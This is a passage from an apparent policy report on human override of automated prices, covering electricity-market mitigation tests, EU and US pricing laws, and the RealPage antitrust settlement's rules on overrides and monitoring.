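3. The impact test calculates the market price twice, once with the offers as submitted and once with the reference levels in place of the offers that failed. The offer fails if it raised the price by more than 200 percent or $100, whichever is lower.
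4. If the offer fails both tests, the operator replaces it with the reference level.

Suppose the $50 plant offers power at $190 and sets the market price at that level. If the operator used the plant's $50 reference level instead, another plant would set the price at $75. The $115 difference exceeds the limit, so the operator replaces the $190 offer with $50. The plant still earns the market price of $75. If other plants were expensive enough to set the price at $110, the difference would be $80 and the $190 offer would stand, even though it is almost four times the reference level.

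Thresholds are tighter where an owner has more power over the price.

| Situation | Conduct threshold | Impact threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Owner is pivotal | 300% or $100 | 200% or $100 |
| Plant is in an area where crowded power lines limit imports | 50% or $25 | 50% or $25 |
| Operator has ordered the plant to produce more | 10% | None |

Where the table gives two figures, the lower one applies.

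The reference level is usually the mean or median, whichever is lower, of the plant's own accepted offers during competitive periods in the previous 90 days, adjusted for fuel prices. If there is too little data, the operator uses market prices in the lowest-priced quarter of the hours when the plant ran, and failing that, the plant's costs. It switches to the cost-based figure in several situations, including when that figure is higher. Owners can report a change in their fuel price, but must provide evidence for it within five business days or risk losing that option for months.

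The tests rarely lead the operator to replace an offer. ISO New England's *2025 Annual Markets Report* (2026) counts 1.9 million hours of plant operation subject to them in 2025. In about 132,000 of those hours, a plant met the first condition, such as having a pivotal owner. The operator replaced offers in 399 hours, or 0.02 percent of the total. More than half of those 399 hours were in the category with the 10 percent threshold.

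A low count could mean that plants compete or that the thresholds are too generous, since they let a pivotal plant with a $50 reference level offer power at $150. The operator's market monitor estimates that offers above cost raised real-time prices by only 5.9 percent in 2025, which suggests that plants compete. It still recommends reviewing the thresholds and basing reference levels more on costs.

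Market software runs the tests and replaces the offers automatically, so no person reviews each one. By the usual definition, this is a limit that people set in advance rather than an override. But a seller or regulator could use the same tests to alert a person.

Few other markets could copy the system in full. ISO New England receives every offer before it calculates the price, and it can recalculate the price with one offer changed. A megawatt-hour is the same product whoever supplies it, and much of its cost is fuel with a published price. The rules require owners to supply data and authorize the operator to act on it. The operator also does not profit from high prices.

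A supermarket meets almost none of these conditions. It knows its own prices but not its rivals' costs, and it can only estimate how customers would have responded to another price. Ride-hailing comes closer to meeting them, since Uber knows every rider's request and every available car and could recalculate a fare without the surge. But Uber earns money from the fare, so someone else would have to check the calculation.

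### The cost of false alarms

If harmful prices are rare, even a fairly accurate trigger will mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose a retailer's software makes 10,000 price changes a day, and 100 of them, or 1 percent, harm buyers. A trigger catches 80 percent of the harmful changes and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It produces 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about one alarm in seven is correct. Reviewing all 575 alarms at three minutes each takes about 29 hours of work a day.

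One person could review 160 alarms in eight hours. If the reviewer took them in random order, they would include about 22 of the 100 harmful prices. The next table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the workload.

| Change | Correct alarms | False alarms | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 495 | 29 |
| Trigger catches every harmful price | 100 | 495 | 30 |
| Trigger wrongly flags 1% instead of 5% | 80 | 99 | 9 |
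| A second test keeps 90% of correct alarms and 10% of false ones | 72 | 50 | 6 |
| Only 0.1% of price changes are harmful | 8 | 500 | 25 |

Reducing false alarms saves far more review work than catching the last few harmful prices adds. A second test, which electricity markets use, works well if it uses information that the first test did not. A retailer cannot rerun its market as electricity markets can, but it can multiply the suspected overcharge by expected sales and review the largest totals first.

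That calculation also shows when review is worth paying for. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour, checking an alarm costs $1.50 and finding a harmful price costs about $11. A price that overcharges 200 shoppers by 50 cents each costs them $100, so it is worth finding. A personalised quote that overcharges one buyer by $5 is not worth finding this way, and a limit built into the software would protect that buyer more cheaply.

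Setting a threshold well usually requires experience. ISO New England opened a new market for reserve power in March 2025 and in 2026 proposed a $3 per megawatt-hour minimum for that market's impact test, so that smaller price effects would not trigger it.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to wait until a price has stayed high for some time. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) simulates a regulator whose penalties fall mainly on periods when prices stay above the competitive level, and fade as prices return to it. The simulation provides the competitive price, but a real regulator would have to estimate it. Buyers also keep paying the high price while the regulator waits.

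### Choosing the fallback price

After a price is flagged, someone still has to decide what buyers should pay instead. If the fallback price is the benchmark, a seller that breaks the limit loses more than the amount it charged above the limit. For example, if the benchmark for a case of water is $20 and the limit is $22, a shop that charges $30 would have to go back to $20. If the fallback were $22, the shop would lose nothing by trying $30 unless it also faced a penalty.

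An outdated benchmark can be a poor fallback. If the shop now pays $24 for the water, returning to $20 would mean losing money on every case, and the shop might stop selling it. Electricity operators reduce this risk by adjusting reference levels for fuel prices. ISO New England also uses the reference level or the plant's own offer, whichever is lower, so that its intervention never raises an offer. A right meant to protect buyers could include the same condition.

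For a personalised price, the median price other buyers pay is a natural fallback. In the 40-buyer example, lowering the $90 price to $55 raises consumer surplus from $250 to $600, and the seller still earns $1,900, more than the $1,800 from its best single price. An audit does not identify one price to replace, so the fallback after an audit would have to be another way of setting prices, such as an earlier version of the software or a version that cannot use rivals' prices.

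The fallback also needs an end date. According to Los Angeles County, California's cap normally lasts 30 days and can be renewed, while the cap on contractors' services lasts 180 days. A cap can last much longer than the emergency that triggered it. The *Price Gouging* page of Cal OES, the state's emergency-services office, listed protections in six counties until 22 June 2026 because of storms in late December 2025.

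ISO New England ties the end of an intervention to the condition that justified it. For a pivotal owner, the replacement lasts until the owner has not been pivotal for one complete hour. Requiring a full hour stops the rule from switching on and off every few minutes. The Texas regulator's $9,000 price had no such automatic end.

A short override may achieve little against software that has learned to collude, as Calvano and colleagues' simulations showed. The override would have to last until someone changed the software.

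### Permitting or compelling an override

A trigger can either allow a person to replace a price or require them to. If it only allows an override, the person can dismiss false alarms, but a manager whose employer profits from high prices can also dismiss the 80 correct alarms. If it requires an override without review, the retailer in the example would replace 495 harmless prices a day.

Electricity rules use both approaches. According to *Criteria for Imposing Mitigation Measures*, New York's grid operator, NYISO, has the same 300 percent or $100 conduct threshold in its general test as New England. NYISO's *ISO Market Power Mitigation Measures* requires the operator to ask the federal energy regulator for permission before acting on abuses of market power that fall below the thresholds.

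A retailer could combine a strict trigger that compels an override with a looser one that sends prices to a human reviewer. Suppose 100 of its 10,000 daily prices are harmful, and the strict trigger catches 30 percent of those while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It would replace 30 harmful prices and about 10 harmless ones a day, and reviewers would handle the remaining alarms. A law could also require reviewers to record why they left a flagged price in place, so that someone could check the decision.

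A compulsory trigger has to produce fewer false alarms in retail than in an electricity market, because a shop cannot undo a mistaken override after the sale. New York's electricity market operator can correct an override made because its fuel data was out of date. If the owner had reported the correct fuel price in time, the operator restores any offer that would have passed with the right data and recalculates the payments. A shop whose price was wrongly lowered cannot bill past customers for the difference.

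## Laws that already let people challenge or replace automated prices

Electricity operators replace suspect offers under rules specific to their industry, and price-gouging laws cap prices during emergencies. Outside these cases, neither EU law nor US state law includes a general right to replace a price set by software, though several laws contain part of one. In the EU, a buyer can sometimes demand that a person review an automated decision, and the staff who supervise certain software must be able to overrule it. US states have mostly required labels on personalised prices or banned them, which restricts the software but doesn't give anyone the power to correct its prices.

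### Asking for a person under EU data protection law

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has restricted decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or "similarly significantly" affect them. According to *Algorithmic Price Discrimination and Consumer Protection*, by Grochowski, Jabłonowska and colleagues, a seller may still make such a decision if the person explicitly consents, if a contract with them requires it, or if EU or national law authorises it. A seller who relies on consent or a contract must at least give the person "the right to obtain human intervention", let them state their view and let them contest the decision.

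Lawyers disagree about whether an ordinary personalised price affects people significantly enough to fall under Article 22. In 2012, the Belgian data protection authority considered an advertisement offering a reduction to be a price offer, which has a legal effect. By that reasoning, Article 22 would cover a personalised price however small the difference. The EU's data protection regulators set a higher threshold in their joint guidelines, which give the example of "prohibitively high prices" that shut someone out of a product or service. Grochowski and colleagues point out that the preamble to a 2019 consumer directive also mentions Article 22 when discussing personalised prices, which suggests that EU lawmakers expected the article to cover at least some of them.

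The two readings give opposite answers for most of the prices in the ZipRecruiter experiments. The GDPR does not protect companies, but if the customers had been people, one quoted $6,292 a month, when the median quote was $277, could argue that the price shut them out, while one quoted $300 could not. The regulators' example also does not settle whether a shopper overcharged 50 cents on hundreds of items a year can count the overcharges together or must treat each as a separate, trivial decision.

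The Belgian reading would create a lot of work, but a large company could manage it because staff would review only the prices that buyers contest. If a retailer made a million personalised offers a week and one buyer in a thousand contested the price, reviews of ten minutes each would take 167 hours a week. Because reviews depend on objections, the right does nothing for buyers who never learn that others paid less.

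A seller might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every price, so that no decision is "solely" automated. The regulators' guidelines don't count token approval as human involvement, and expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result. The EU's Court of Justice also read Article 22 broadly in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score in its decision.

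Even where Article 22 applies, it sets no benchmark or fallback price. An employee reviewing a €90 quote must consider the buyer's objection but may conclude that €90 is right. Consent may protect buyers better. Grochowski and colleagues report that most legal scholars doubt that a contract ever requires personalised pricing, which leaves consent as the safest legal basis for it. A buyer who refuses consent should then get a price that does not depend on her data, which in effect lets her reject the software's price in advance. However, she may give up a discount without knowing it, and sellers can design consent screens that steer her towards agreeing.

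The article may soon change, because the European Commission proposed in 2025 to make it easier for companies to rely on the contract exception. In October 2026, member states agreed on a negotiating position on the wider package of GDPR amendments, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members have agreed on theirs.

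### What EU consumer law adds

Since 2022, online sellers in the EU have had to tell consumers when they have personalised a price through automated decision-making. They do not have to disclose which data they used or what other buyers pay, so a buyer cannot tell from the notice whether her price is high or low.

A buyer can also withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days. If she finds the same product at a lower price, she can place a new order and cancel the old one without anyone's permission. But she has to find the lower price in time, and the seller's software may keep showing her the higher one. The right doesn't cover food that spoils quickly.

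For services, the withdrawal rules come close to setting a benchmark. A customer who withdraws after starting to use a service owes a share of the total price, or a share based on market value if the total price is excessive. In *PE Digital* (2020), the Court of Justice held that one factor in deciding whether a price is excessive is what the trader charges other consumers under the same conditions. If a customer withdraws after ten days from a subscription that costs her €365 a year, she would normally owe €10. If other customers pay €182.50 and a court finds her price excessive, she might owe about €5. The rule covers only those ten days, and a customer who stays for the year still owes €365.

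Grochowski and colleagues conclude that an EU country could let its courts review individual prices for fairness but could not ban personalised pricing outright or require further disclosures about it. The EU's directive on unfair contract terms does not let judges assess whether a clearly stated price is fair, but it sets only a minimum level of protection, so a country may give its judges that power. The directives on consumer rights and unfair commercial practices, however, prevent countries from adding protections of their own.

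The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would add a narrow ban. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 13 would forbid personalised prices based on profiling that are likely to harm the buyer, but only when the seller is reasonably sure that the buyer is vulnerable or under 18. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) lists age, credulity, disability and personal circumstances as the sources of vulnerability. Traders would not have to process extra data to find out whether the ban protects a customer, so a seller who knows little about its customers' circumstances could rarely break the rule, while one whose software infers that someone is grieving or in debt would run a greater risk of breaking it.

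The proposal also includes a right to human customer service, but only for problems in an ongoing contract that other means have not solved, according to Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The right would not cover a person deciding whether to accept a quote, because they have no contract yet. Sellers would have to tell consumers waiting in a virtual queue, as for concert tickets, how the price is changing and the most it could reach.

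Article 26 would give buyers some control over software agents that shop for them. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a consumer would choose on first use whether to confirm every contract, none, or only some, such as those above a maximum price. Whatever she chose, she would have to confirm any contract that the agent's provider earns money for proposing. That rule targets the problem in Affonso's simulation, where a platform learned to rank products largely by what sellers paid. Confirmation would let the consumer refuse a price, but not replace it with a lower one.

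The Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the proposal, which would apply 12 months after entering into force. In cross-border cases, the Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover.

### Colorado's appeal

Colorado came closer than any other state to letting people appeal an automated price. Its AI Act, as passed in 2024, covered "consequential decisions" about services such as housing, insurance, lending and health care. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *A Price to Pay*, these included decisions that significantly affected "the cost or terms of" the services, as well as whether a person could get them. A decision that set someone's rent or interest rate could therefore qualify.

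When software contributed substantially to a decision against a consumer, the Act required the company using it to explain the main reasons, let her correct wrong personal data and offer an appeal. A person had to review the appeal if technically feasible. If a lender's software charged an applicant 12 percent interest because its records still showed a debt she had repaid, she could correct the record and ask someone to decide again. An applicant whose data were accurate could still appeal, but the Act set no standard for when a rate was too high.

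In 2025 Colorado's legislature postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026 to leave time for changes. The 2024 wording is therefore more useful as a model for how people could appeal a price than as a guide to what Coloradans can now demand.

### Staff who can overrule the software

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that human overseers can understand their limits, avoid trusting them too much, and "disregard, override or reverse the output". It does not give customers these powers. The systems it covers include those that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance, but not those that set prices for car insurance, rents, fares or groceries.

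Suppose an insurer's software misreads an old diagnosis and quotes a customer €140 a month for health cover. An overseer must be able to set the quote aside and charge €110 instead. But the article does not require her to change the quote, or give the customer a right to make her review it. It also does not protect an overseer whose employer dislikes how often she lowers prices. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems until 2 December 2027.

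The EU's 2024 directive on platform work applies to companies, such as ride-hailing and delivery apps, that use software to organise work. They must employ enough people to oversee automated decisions, including those that set a worker's earnings and the price of each task. These people must have the authority to do the job, including to override decisions, and the company may not dismiss or discipline them for using it. A courier who thinks the software underpaid her can ask for an explanation and a review, and the company has to answer within two weeks.

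That combination comes close to an override right. The directive specifies who holds the authority, protects her from her employer and lets the affected person start the process. Overseers still choose whether to raise a courier's pay, but they know the courier will get a written reply that she can dispute. Countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It covers what platforms pay workers, not what they charge customers, so a reviewer who is protected when she raises a driver's pay would have no such protection if she lowered the passenger's fare.

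Securities rules require a cruder power. Under EU rules in force since 2018, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel "any or all of its unexecuted orders" immediately, a function commonly called a kill switch. Staff must watch the trading as it happens, and their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Faulty trading software can cause large losses quickly. In August 2012, it lost Knight Capital, an American broker, more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

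Suppose software offers 10,000 shares at $10 each when they are worth $100, and buyers take 3,000 before a trader reacts. The switch cancels the offer of the other 7,000, but does not by itself undo the sales or set a better price. The lack of a replacement price hardly matters on a stock exchange, because other traders keep quoting prices, but a supermarket that switched off its pricing software would still need a price for everything on its shelves.

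### Labels

Since 10 November 2025, New York State has required personalised prices to carry the label "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the National Retail Federation, a trade group, had sued to block the law, arguing that it violated the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak.

The wording is the same whether the algorithm raised the price or lowered it. Connecticut's more informative label, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, reads "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". It will apply to online sellers that the state's separate ban does not cover, and National Law Review notes that they need not display it if the price is discounted or is a genuine market price. Connecticut's label gives shoppers a reason to look elsewhere, but neither label tells them how much they could save.

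The Federal Trade Commission has moved more slowly. On 14 April 2026 it published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, the stage at which an agency asks questions before it drafts a rule. The notice is mainly about fees in online food and grocery delivery, but the commission also used it to ask whether platforms tell customers when they charge personalised prices, according to a law firm's alert on Mondaq (2026). In May, 16 state attorneys general urged the commission to write a separate rule on personalised pricing. As of August 2026, the commission had not proposed one.

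### Bans on personalised prices

More than 40 bills on surveillance pricing were pending in over two dozen states in summer 2026. Three states have enacted bans, and a New York ban awaits a signature.

| Place | Who the ban covers | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Food stores of at least 15,000 square feet and food-delivery services | In force since 1 October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retail sellers and third-party delivery services | Takes effect on 1 July 2027 |
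| New Jersey | Grocery sellers | Signed on 23 July 2026 |
| New York State | Most businesses, but not insurers | Passed on 4 June 2026, unsigned on 24 November |
| New York City | Any business selling to consumers in the city | Passed on 12 November 2026, to take effect a year after becoming law |
| California (AB 2564) | None, because the bill failed | Missed its final vote on 31 August 2026 |

California's surveillance pricing bill passed both houses but needed a final Assembly vote by midnight on the last day of the session and missed that deadline, according to Novak (2026), *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk*. Supporters now need a new bill.

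New York's One Fair Price Act is the broadest of the state laws. International Business Times UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of 2026 to act on it. Legislators removed a clause that would have let individual shoppers sue, so the state attorney general would enforce the act. WXXI News' *NY lawmakers vote to ban 'surveillance pricing,' but digital price tags survive* (2026) reports that a first violation would cost up to $5,000 plus restitution to customers, and later ones up to $20,000 each.

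The sponsors are still pressing Hochul to sign the Act. In their Bronx Times opinion piece, *Governor Hochul*, they say ZipRecruiter's profits rose 84 percent when it used customers' data to set prices. That figure matches the rise in revenue in Dubé and Misra's second experiment. But charging everyone $249 achieved about four fifths of that rise, and the Act would allow a higher price if it applied to everyone.

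The bans also have to separate harmful personalisation from discounts that shoppers like. New York's bill would permit "just for you" coupons for items a family often buys, but not a discount that tempts a shopper to buy an item already in her cart. Mike Durant, who represents the state's grocery stores, told WXXI News that some members would stop offering loyalty programmes because the rules are unclear.

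Maryland's law restricts only price increases. A covered seller may not use a shopper's personal data to charge her more for food, but it may still offer her many kinds of promotion. In the 40-buyer example, this could remove the $90 price and keep the $25 one, which is the best outcome for buyers. But the seller controls the reference price that determines what counts as "more", so a shop could set the list price at $90 and give personalised discounts to everyone it expects to refuse that price. Maryland's lawmakers also dropped wording that would have covered prices set for a "group of consumers", as National Law Review notes, so software that sorts shoppers into groups may escape part of the ban.

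Unlike the state laws, New York City's ban on surveillance pricing, which the council approved by 44 votes to 5, would require businesses that offer personalised discounts, which remain legal in some forms, to let consumers ask which of their data were considered in setting a price and how they were used. The answers could help consumers contest a price, although the law does not oblige anyone to change it. Mayor Zohran Mamdani supports the measure and has 30 days to sign it, after which it becomes law without his signature, according to Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*.

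A Minnesota bill described by the Future of Privacy Forum would go furthest by banning sellers from using AI to adjust prices in real time. People or simpler programs would set prices instead. The bill would outlaw surge pricing and automatic markdowns along with harmful prices, and evidence from ride-hailing suggests that many buyers would be worse off.

### Vendors that push their prices

California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates "common pricing algorithms", which are methods that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price. The law forbids their use as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also bars anyone who uses or distributes such an algorithm from coercing another person into adopting the price it recommends, which protects businesses from pressure by pricing vendors.

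The ban on coercion protects a client who wants to reject a recommendation, but it does not require the vendor to provide an override function. It also does not define "coerces", and National Law Review expects the courts to do so. A vendor that cancelled the contract of any landlord who rejected too many recommended rents would be an obvious target for a lawsuit. It is much less clear whether demanding a written reason for each rejection, as the government alleged RealPage did, is coercion. The RealPage judgment forbids the company to impede overrides, so enforcing it does not require a court to decide what counts as coercion.

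Connecticut has instead banned rent-setting software that uses competitors' non-public data, effective January 2026. New York State passed a similar ban, but a federal court has blocked it, treating the software's recommendations as commercial speech. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, in *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026), thinks the same reasoning could threaten parts of New York City's new ban. A law protecting a client's freedom to reject a recommendation would probably be easier to defend, since the vendor could still recommend any price.

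### A box of crackers

Two shoppers use the same grocery app at the same moment to order the same box of crackers from the same store. One pays $4.00 and the other $4.92, a 23 percent gap, which is the largest that Consumer Reports and its partners found in their Instacart test. If the software charged the second shopper more because her purchase history suggested she would not compare prices, her legal options would depend on where she lives.

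| Law | What the shopper can do | What others can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Ask for a person to review the price, if 92 cents counts as a significant effect | A regulator can order the seller to comply |
| EU consumer law | Read the notice, and return the crackers within 14 days | An authority can penalise a missing notice |
| Proposed EU Digital Fairness Act | Complain, if she is a minor or vulnerable and the seller knows it | The Commission or a national authority can fine the seller |
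| Colorado's AI Act, 2024 text | Nothing, because groceries are not covered | Nothing |
| New York State's current law | Read the label | The attorney general can act on a missing label |
| New York City's ban, once in effect | Ask which data the seller used and how | The city can seek penalties and restitution |
| Maryland's ban | Complain | The state can penalise a seller that does not fix the violation within 45 days |
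| New Jersey's ban | Sue for up to three times her loss | The attorney general can order the seller to stop, and seek fines |
| California's AB 325 | Nothing, unless competitors used a common algorithm | Nothing, with the same exception |

Of these laws, only the GDPR could lead one of the seller's employees to review and replace her price, and only if a court accepted the broad reading of Article 22. If the bans deter the seller, she pays $4.00 without having to complain or even know about the risk. That is better for her than a review, which would take more time than 92 cents is worth.

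If these laws fail to deter a seller, the shopper can recover little, though the seller risks large penalties. In New Jersey, triple damages on her 92-cent overcharge come to $2.76. Sources disagree on the state's fines. Mondaq gives a maximum of $50,000 per violation, while WHYY's *New Jersey Gov. Sherrill signs the Fair Price Protection Act* gives $10,000 for a first offence and $20,000 for later ones. New York City's bill counts each affected consumer or transaction separately, so a seller that overcharged 10,000 shoppers by 92 cents would take in $9,200 and risk penalties of up to $10 million. The city could also seek restitution, but Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz notes that the bill gives no method for measuring it. The $4.00 her neighbour paid is the obvious benchmark, but the choice would be less clear if other shoppers paid $4.40.

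Most of these bans would not cover a purely random price. Instacart said its price differences came from randomised tests, not personal data. New York's bill might still cover such prices, because it defines personal data as anything that "could reasonably be linked" to a customer or device, according to a second alert on Mondaq (2026). An app that sorts shoppers into test groups by account number arguably uses such data, even though the number can't be used to predict what they would pay. Nobody has tested that argument in court.

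If the software charged every shopper the same $4.92 because it had learned not to undercut a rival, the label requirements and bans on personalised pricing would not apply. Article 22 would not apply either, because the seller used no personal data. California's law would help only if the two stores shared an algorithm.

In the EU, the courier who delivers the crackers has a stronger right to challenge an automated price than the shopper who buys them. If the app's software sets her pay for the trip at €3.10 and she thinks it should be €4, she can ask for a review. The company must have staff with the authority to overrule the software, and those staff must be protected from dismissal for doing so. None of these laws would give the same protection to a store employee who noticed the $4.92 price and changed it to $4.00.

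## Enforcing a right to override

When a law grants a right to override, someone has to check whether people can use it. The US judgment against RealPage, for example, explicitly protects overriding and makes RealPage pay for a monitor. RealPage and the government agreed on the terms in November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

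### Pressure to accept

RealPage's clients could always reject a recommended rent, but the government alleged that RealPage made this slow and unpleasant. According to the amended complaint, printed in the Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), a property manager who wanted a different rent had to give a reason that the software could not have taken into account, such as building work nearby. A RealPage pricing adviser read the reason and, if he disagreed, took the dispute to the landlord's regional manager, who was usually the property manager's boss.

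Auto-accept accepts price changes within set limits, so landlords had no occasion to override those changes. RealPage allegedly trained advisers to persuade reluctant landlords to switch it on with limits of 0 percent, at which it accepts no changes. The adviser then only had to persuade the landlord to widen the limits. Landlords who bought the advisory service also agreed to judge the software by revenue growth instead of occupancy, and to align leasing agents' commissions with that goal.

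The software also tilted its recommendations upward before any manager saw them. The government called the software's minimum rent a "hard floor" and its maximum a "soft ceiling". Suppose these were $1,800 and $2,200 for a one-bedroom apartment. If the forecast pointed to $1,700 in a slump, the software recommended $1,800, but if it pointed to $2,300 in a boom, the software could recommend $2,300. A manager who wanted to charge $1,700 had to argue against a recommendation that looked like the bottom of the market.

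RealPage asked the court to dismiss the case. In public, it blamed a housing shortage and said landlords could reject its advice. The complaint's own figures give the argument about rejecting advice some support, since by RealPage's count landlords turned down at least half of the recommendations for new leases. The government replied that nearly 60 percent of final rents were within 2.5 percent of the recommendation, which is $50 on a rent of $2,000. It also cited a RealPage employee who thought the gap between the recommended and final rent measured the software's influence better than the acceptance rate did. RealPage settled before any court decided who was right.

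### What RealPage must now allow

Under the text the Justice Department filed, RealPage may not offer software that "prohibits, disincentivizes, or impedes in any way" a user's ability to reject or override a recommendation. It also may not require users to accept recommendations, reward them for accepting, or reward its own employees for getting clients to accept.

The broad wording covers methods that nobody has invented yet, but people could dispute whether it covers some existing ones. Reporting a manager to her boss for overriding would almost certainly count as a disincentive. Letting her accept 20 recommendations with one click but reject them only one at a time would probably count as an impediment, though it does not appear in the text. Advisers may still discuss rents with an individual landlord if they rely only on public data and that landlord's own data, so an adviser who phoned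 after every override could describe the calls as advice.

A landlord who wants auto-accept must now set its limits individually, which rules out the old defaults.

The rules on rises and falls apply to the recommendations. The software limits how far a recommended rent can move from the previous day's. That limit must now be the same percentage in both directions, and the landlord chooses the percentage. RealPage must also give landlords the option of letting recommendations go as far below the floor as they go above the ceiling. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement, says this removes the difference between the hard floor and the soft ceiling. If a landlord in the example allows 5 percent each way, the software can recommend anything from $1,710 to $2,310. In the slump, it could recommend $1,710 instead of $1,800.

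However, the requirement of equal limits does not mention auto-accept. A landlord could apparently let the software automatically apply every increase of up to 5 percent while requiring a person to approve every reduction, which could delay reductions. RealPage would take a risk by offering such a setting, because the government's summary describes the rule as covering "any limit" on increases and decreases.

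Two further clauses cover how the software calculates a rent. It may no longer reduce the number of leases a building aims to sign, a change that would raise the recommended rent. Once a building reaches its target occupancy, the software may use only that building's own information to raise the recommended rent.

### Asking staff for a reason

The judgment still lets landlords record in RealPage's software why their staff rejected or overrode a price. An employer may want these records for ordinary reasons, such as spotting a manager who gives friends low rents or learning that the software keeps mispricing ground-floor apartments.

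The same records could bring back much of the old pressure. If a manager is responsible for 20 floor plans and each form takes three minutes, overriding every recommendation takes an hour, while accepting them all takes one click. None of the pricing experiments tested the effect of requiring a written reason. But hotel managers mostly copied the recommended price when setting their own took only slightly more effort, so even a short form would probably make overrides rarer.

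Who reads the form probably matters too. Under the alleged system, it went to an adviser whose employer sold the software. The judgment allows a landlord to send it instead to a supervisor whose bonus depends on revenue.

A landlord could collect reasons without discouraging overrides by asking managers to explain any rent change above a set amount, whether or not they accepted the recommendation. The form would then take as long when a manager accepts a large increase as when she replaces it. Scrapping the records would be a mistake, because they are the easiest way to find out whether overrides have become rarer.

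### The monitor and the court

The government chooses a monitor, the court approves the choice and RealPage pays. RealPage may propose three candidates, but the government can ignore them. The monitor may interview staff, hire consultants and inspect the software's code and documents showing how RealPage trains its models and how the software sets rents. RealPage can object to the monitor's actions only on grounds of malfeasance, and it may not retaliate against an employee or client who gives the monitor information.

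The monitor serves for three years, starting when the work plan is final, and the government can add up to 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four. If the judgment runs the full seven years, nobody outside RealPage will be checking continuously for at least the last two, and the government will depend on inspections it requests and on RealPage's own reports.

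RealPage's compliance officer must audit the software features twice a year, and its general counsel must certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company has obeyed the rules on data and on overrides. Pricing advisers must also sign a statement under penalty of perjury, but it covers only the sharing of landlords' data. An adviser who pressured a manager to accept a rent could sign it truthfully, and the general counsel might never learn of the pressure.

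If the government thinks RealPage has broken the terms, it can ask the court to hold the company in contempt. US courts normally require clear and convincing evidence of contempt, but RealPage has agreed to a preponderance of the evidence standard, so the government has to show only that a violation is more likely than not. If the government succeeds, RealPage must pay its legal and expert costs, and the court may extend the judgment. The government can also reopen the case within five years, without showing a violation, if it decides that the terms have not fully repaired the harm to competition.

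There is no public evidence yet on whether RealPage is complying. The company had 180 days to change its software, counted from an interim order that the parties filed in November 2025, so the new rules should have taken full effect around the middle of 2026. The monitor's first report is due six months after the government approves the work plan. The public may learn little from it, because neither the monitor nor the government may release the reports except in legal proceedings or where the law requires it. Renters could file a freedom-of-information request, but confidential business information is exempt.

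### Objections to the settlement

Federal law gives the public 60 days to comment on an antitrust settlement before a judge decides whether it is in the public interest. The most detailed of the eight comments on the RealPage settlement, the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), argues that letting landlords reject the software's recommendations does little to protect renters. If the software recommended an arbitrary 20 percent increase to every client in a city, each landlord could safely raise rents by 10 percent, expecting competitors to do something similar. Rents would rise 10 percent even though every landlord had overridden the software.

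The institute therefore wants the government to check the gap between recommended and final rents, and to keep tracking rents in the affected cities. Both would help, but a small gap doesn't prove that the software influenced a landlord, because she and the software may both have judged the market correctly. The monitor could test for influence by having managers, on randomly chosen days, enter a rent before they see the software's figure. If their rents averaged $2,000 on those days and $2,060 on others, the recommendation would be adding about $60.

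The institute also found an ambiguity in the ban on using competitors' private data to calculate a recommendation. The definitions could mean that the ban covers only data from landlords who aren't RealPage clients. The institute thinks the stricter reading is correct but expects RealPage to prefer the looser one.

The 2010 settlement with Ticketmaster, the ticket seller that had merged with the concert promoter Live Nation, forbade the company to threaten venues with fewer concerts if they chose another ticket seller. Live Nation later maintained that telling a venue it might get fewer concerts was not a threat. Ten years after the settlement, the government had to ask the court for clearer terms.

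RealPage could make a similar argument about overrides. An adviser might tell a landlord that buildings whose managers override often earn less, and call it a fact. The judgment is better suited to this kind of dispute than the Ticketmaster terms were. The court must interpret each clause in light of the judgment's purpose of restoring competition, and can find contempt even where the wording is not "clear and unambiguous on its face".

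The Justice Department responded in *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2026) that it had considered the comments and still supported the settlement. Perlman (2026) reported on 1 May, in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*, that the department had told the court the deal fully resolved the problem. The judge approved the settlement within three weeks.

### The landlords' settlements

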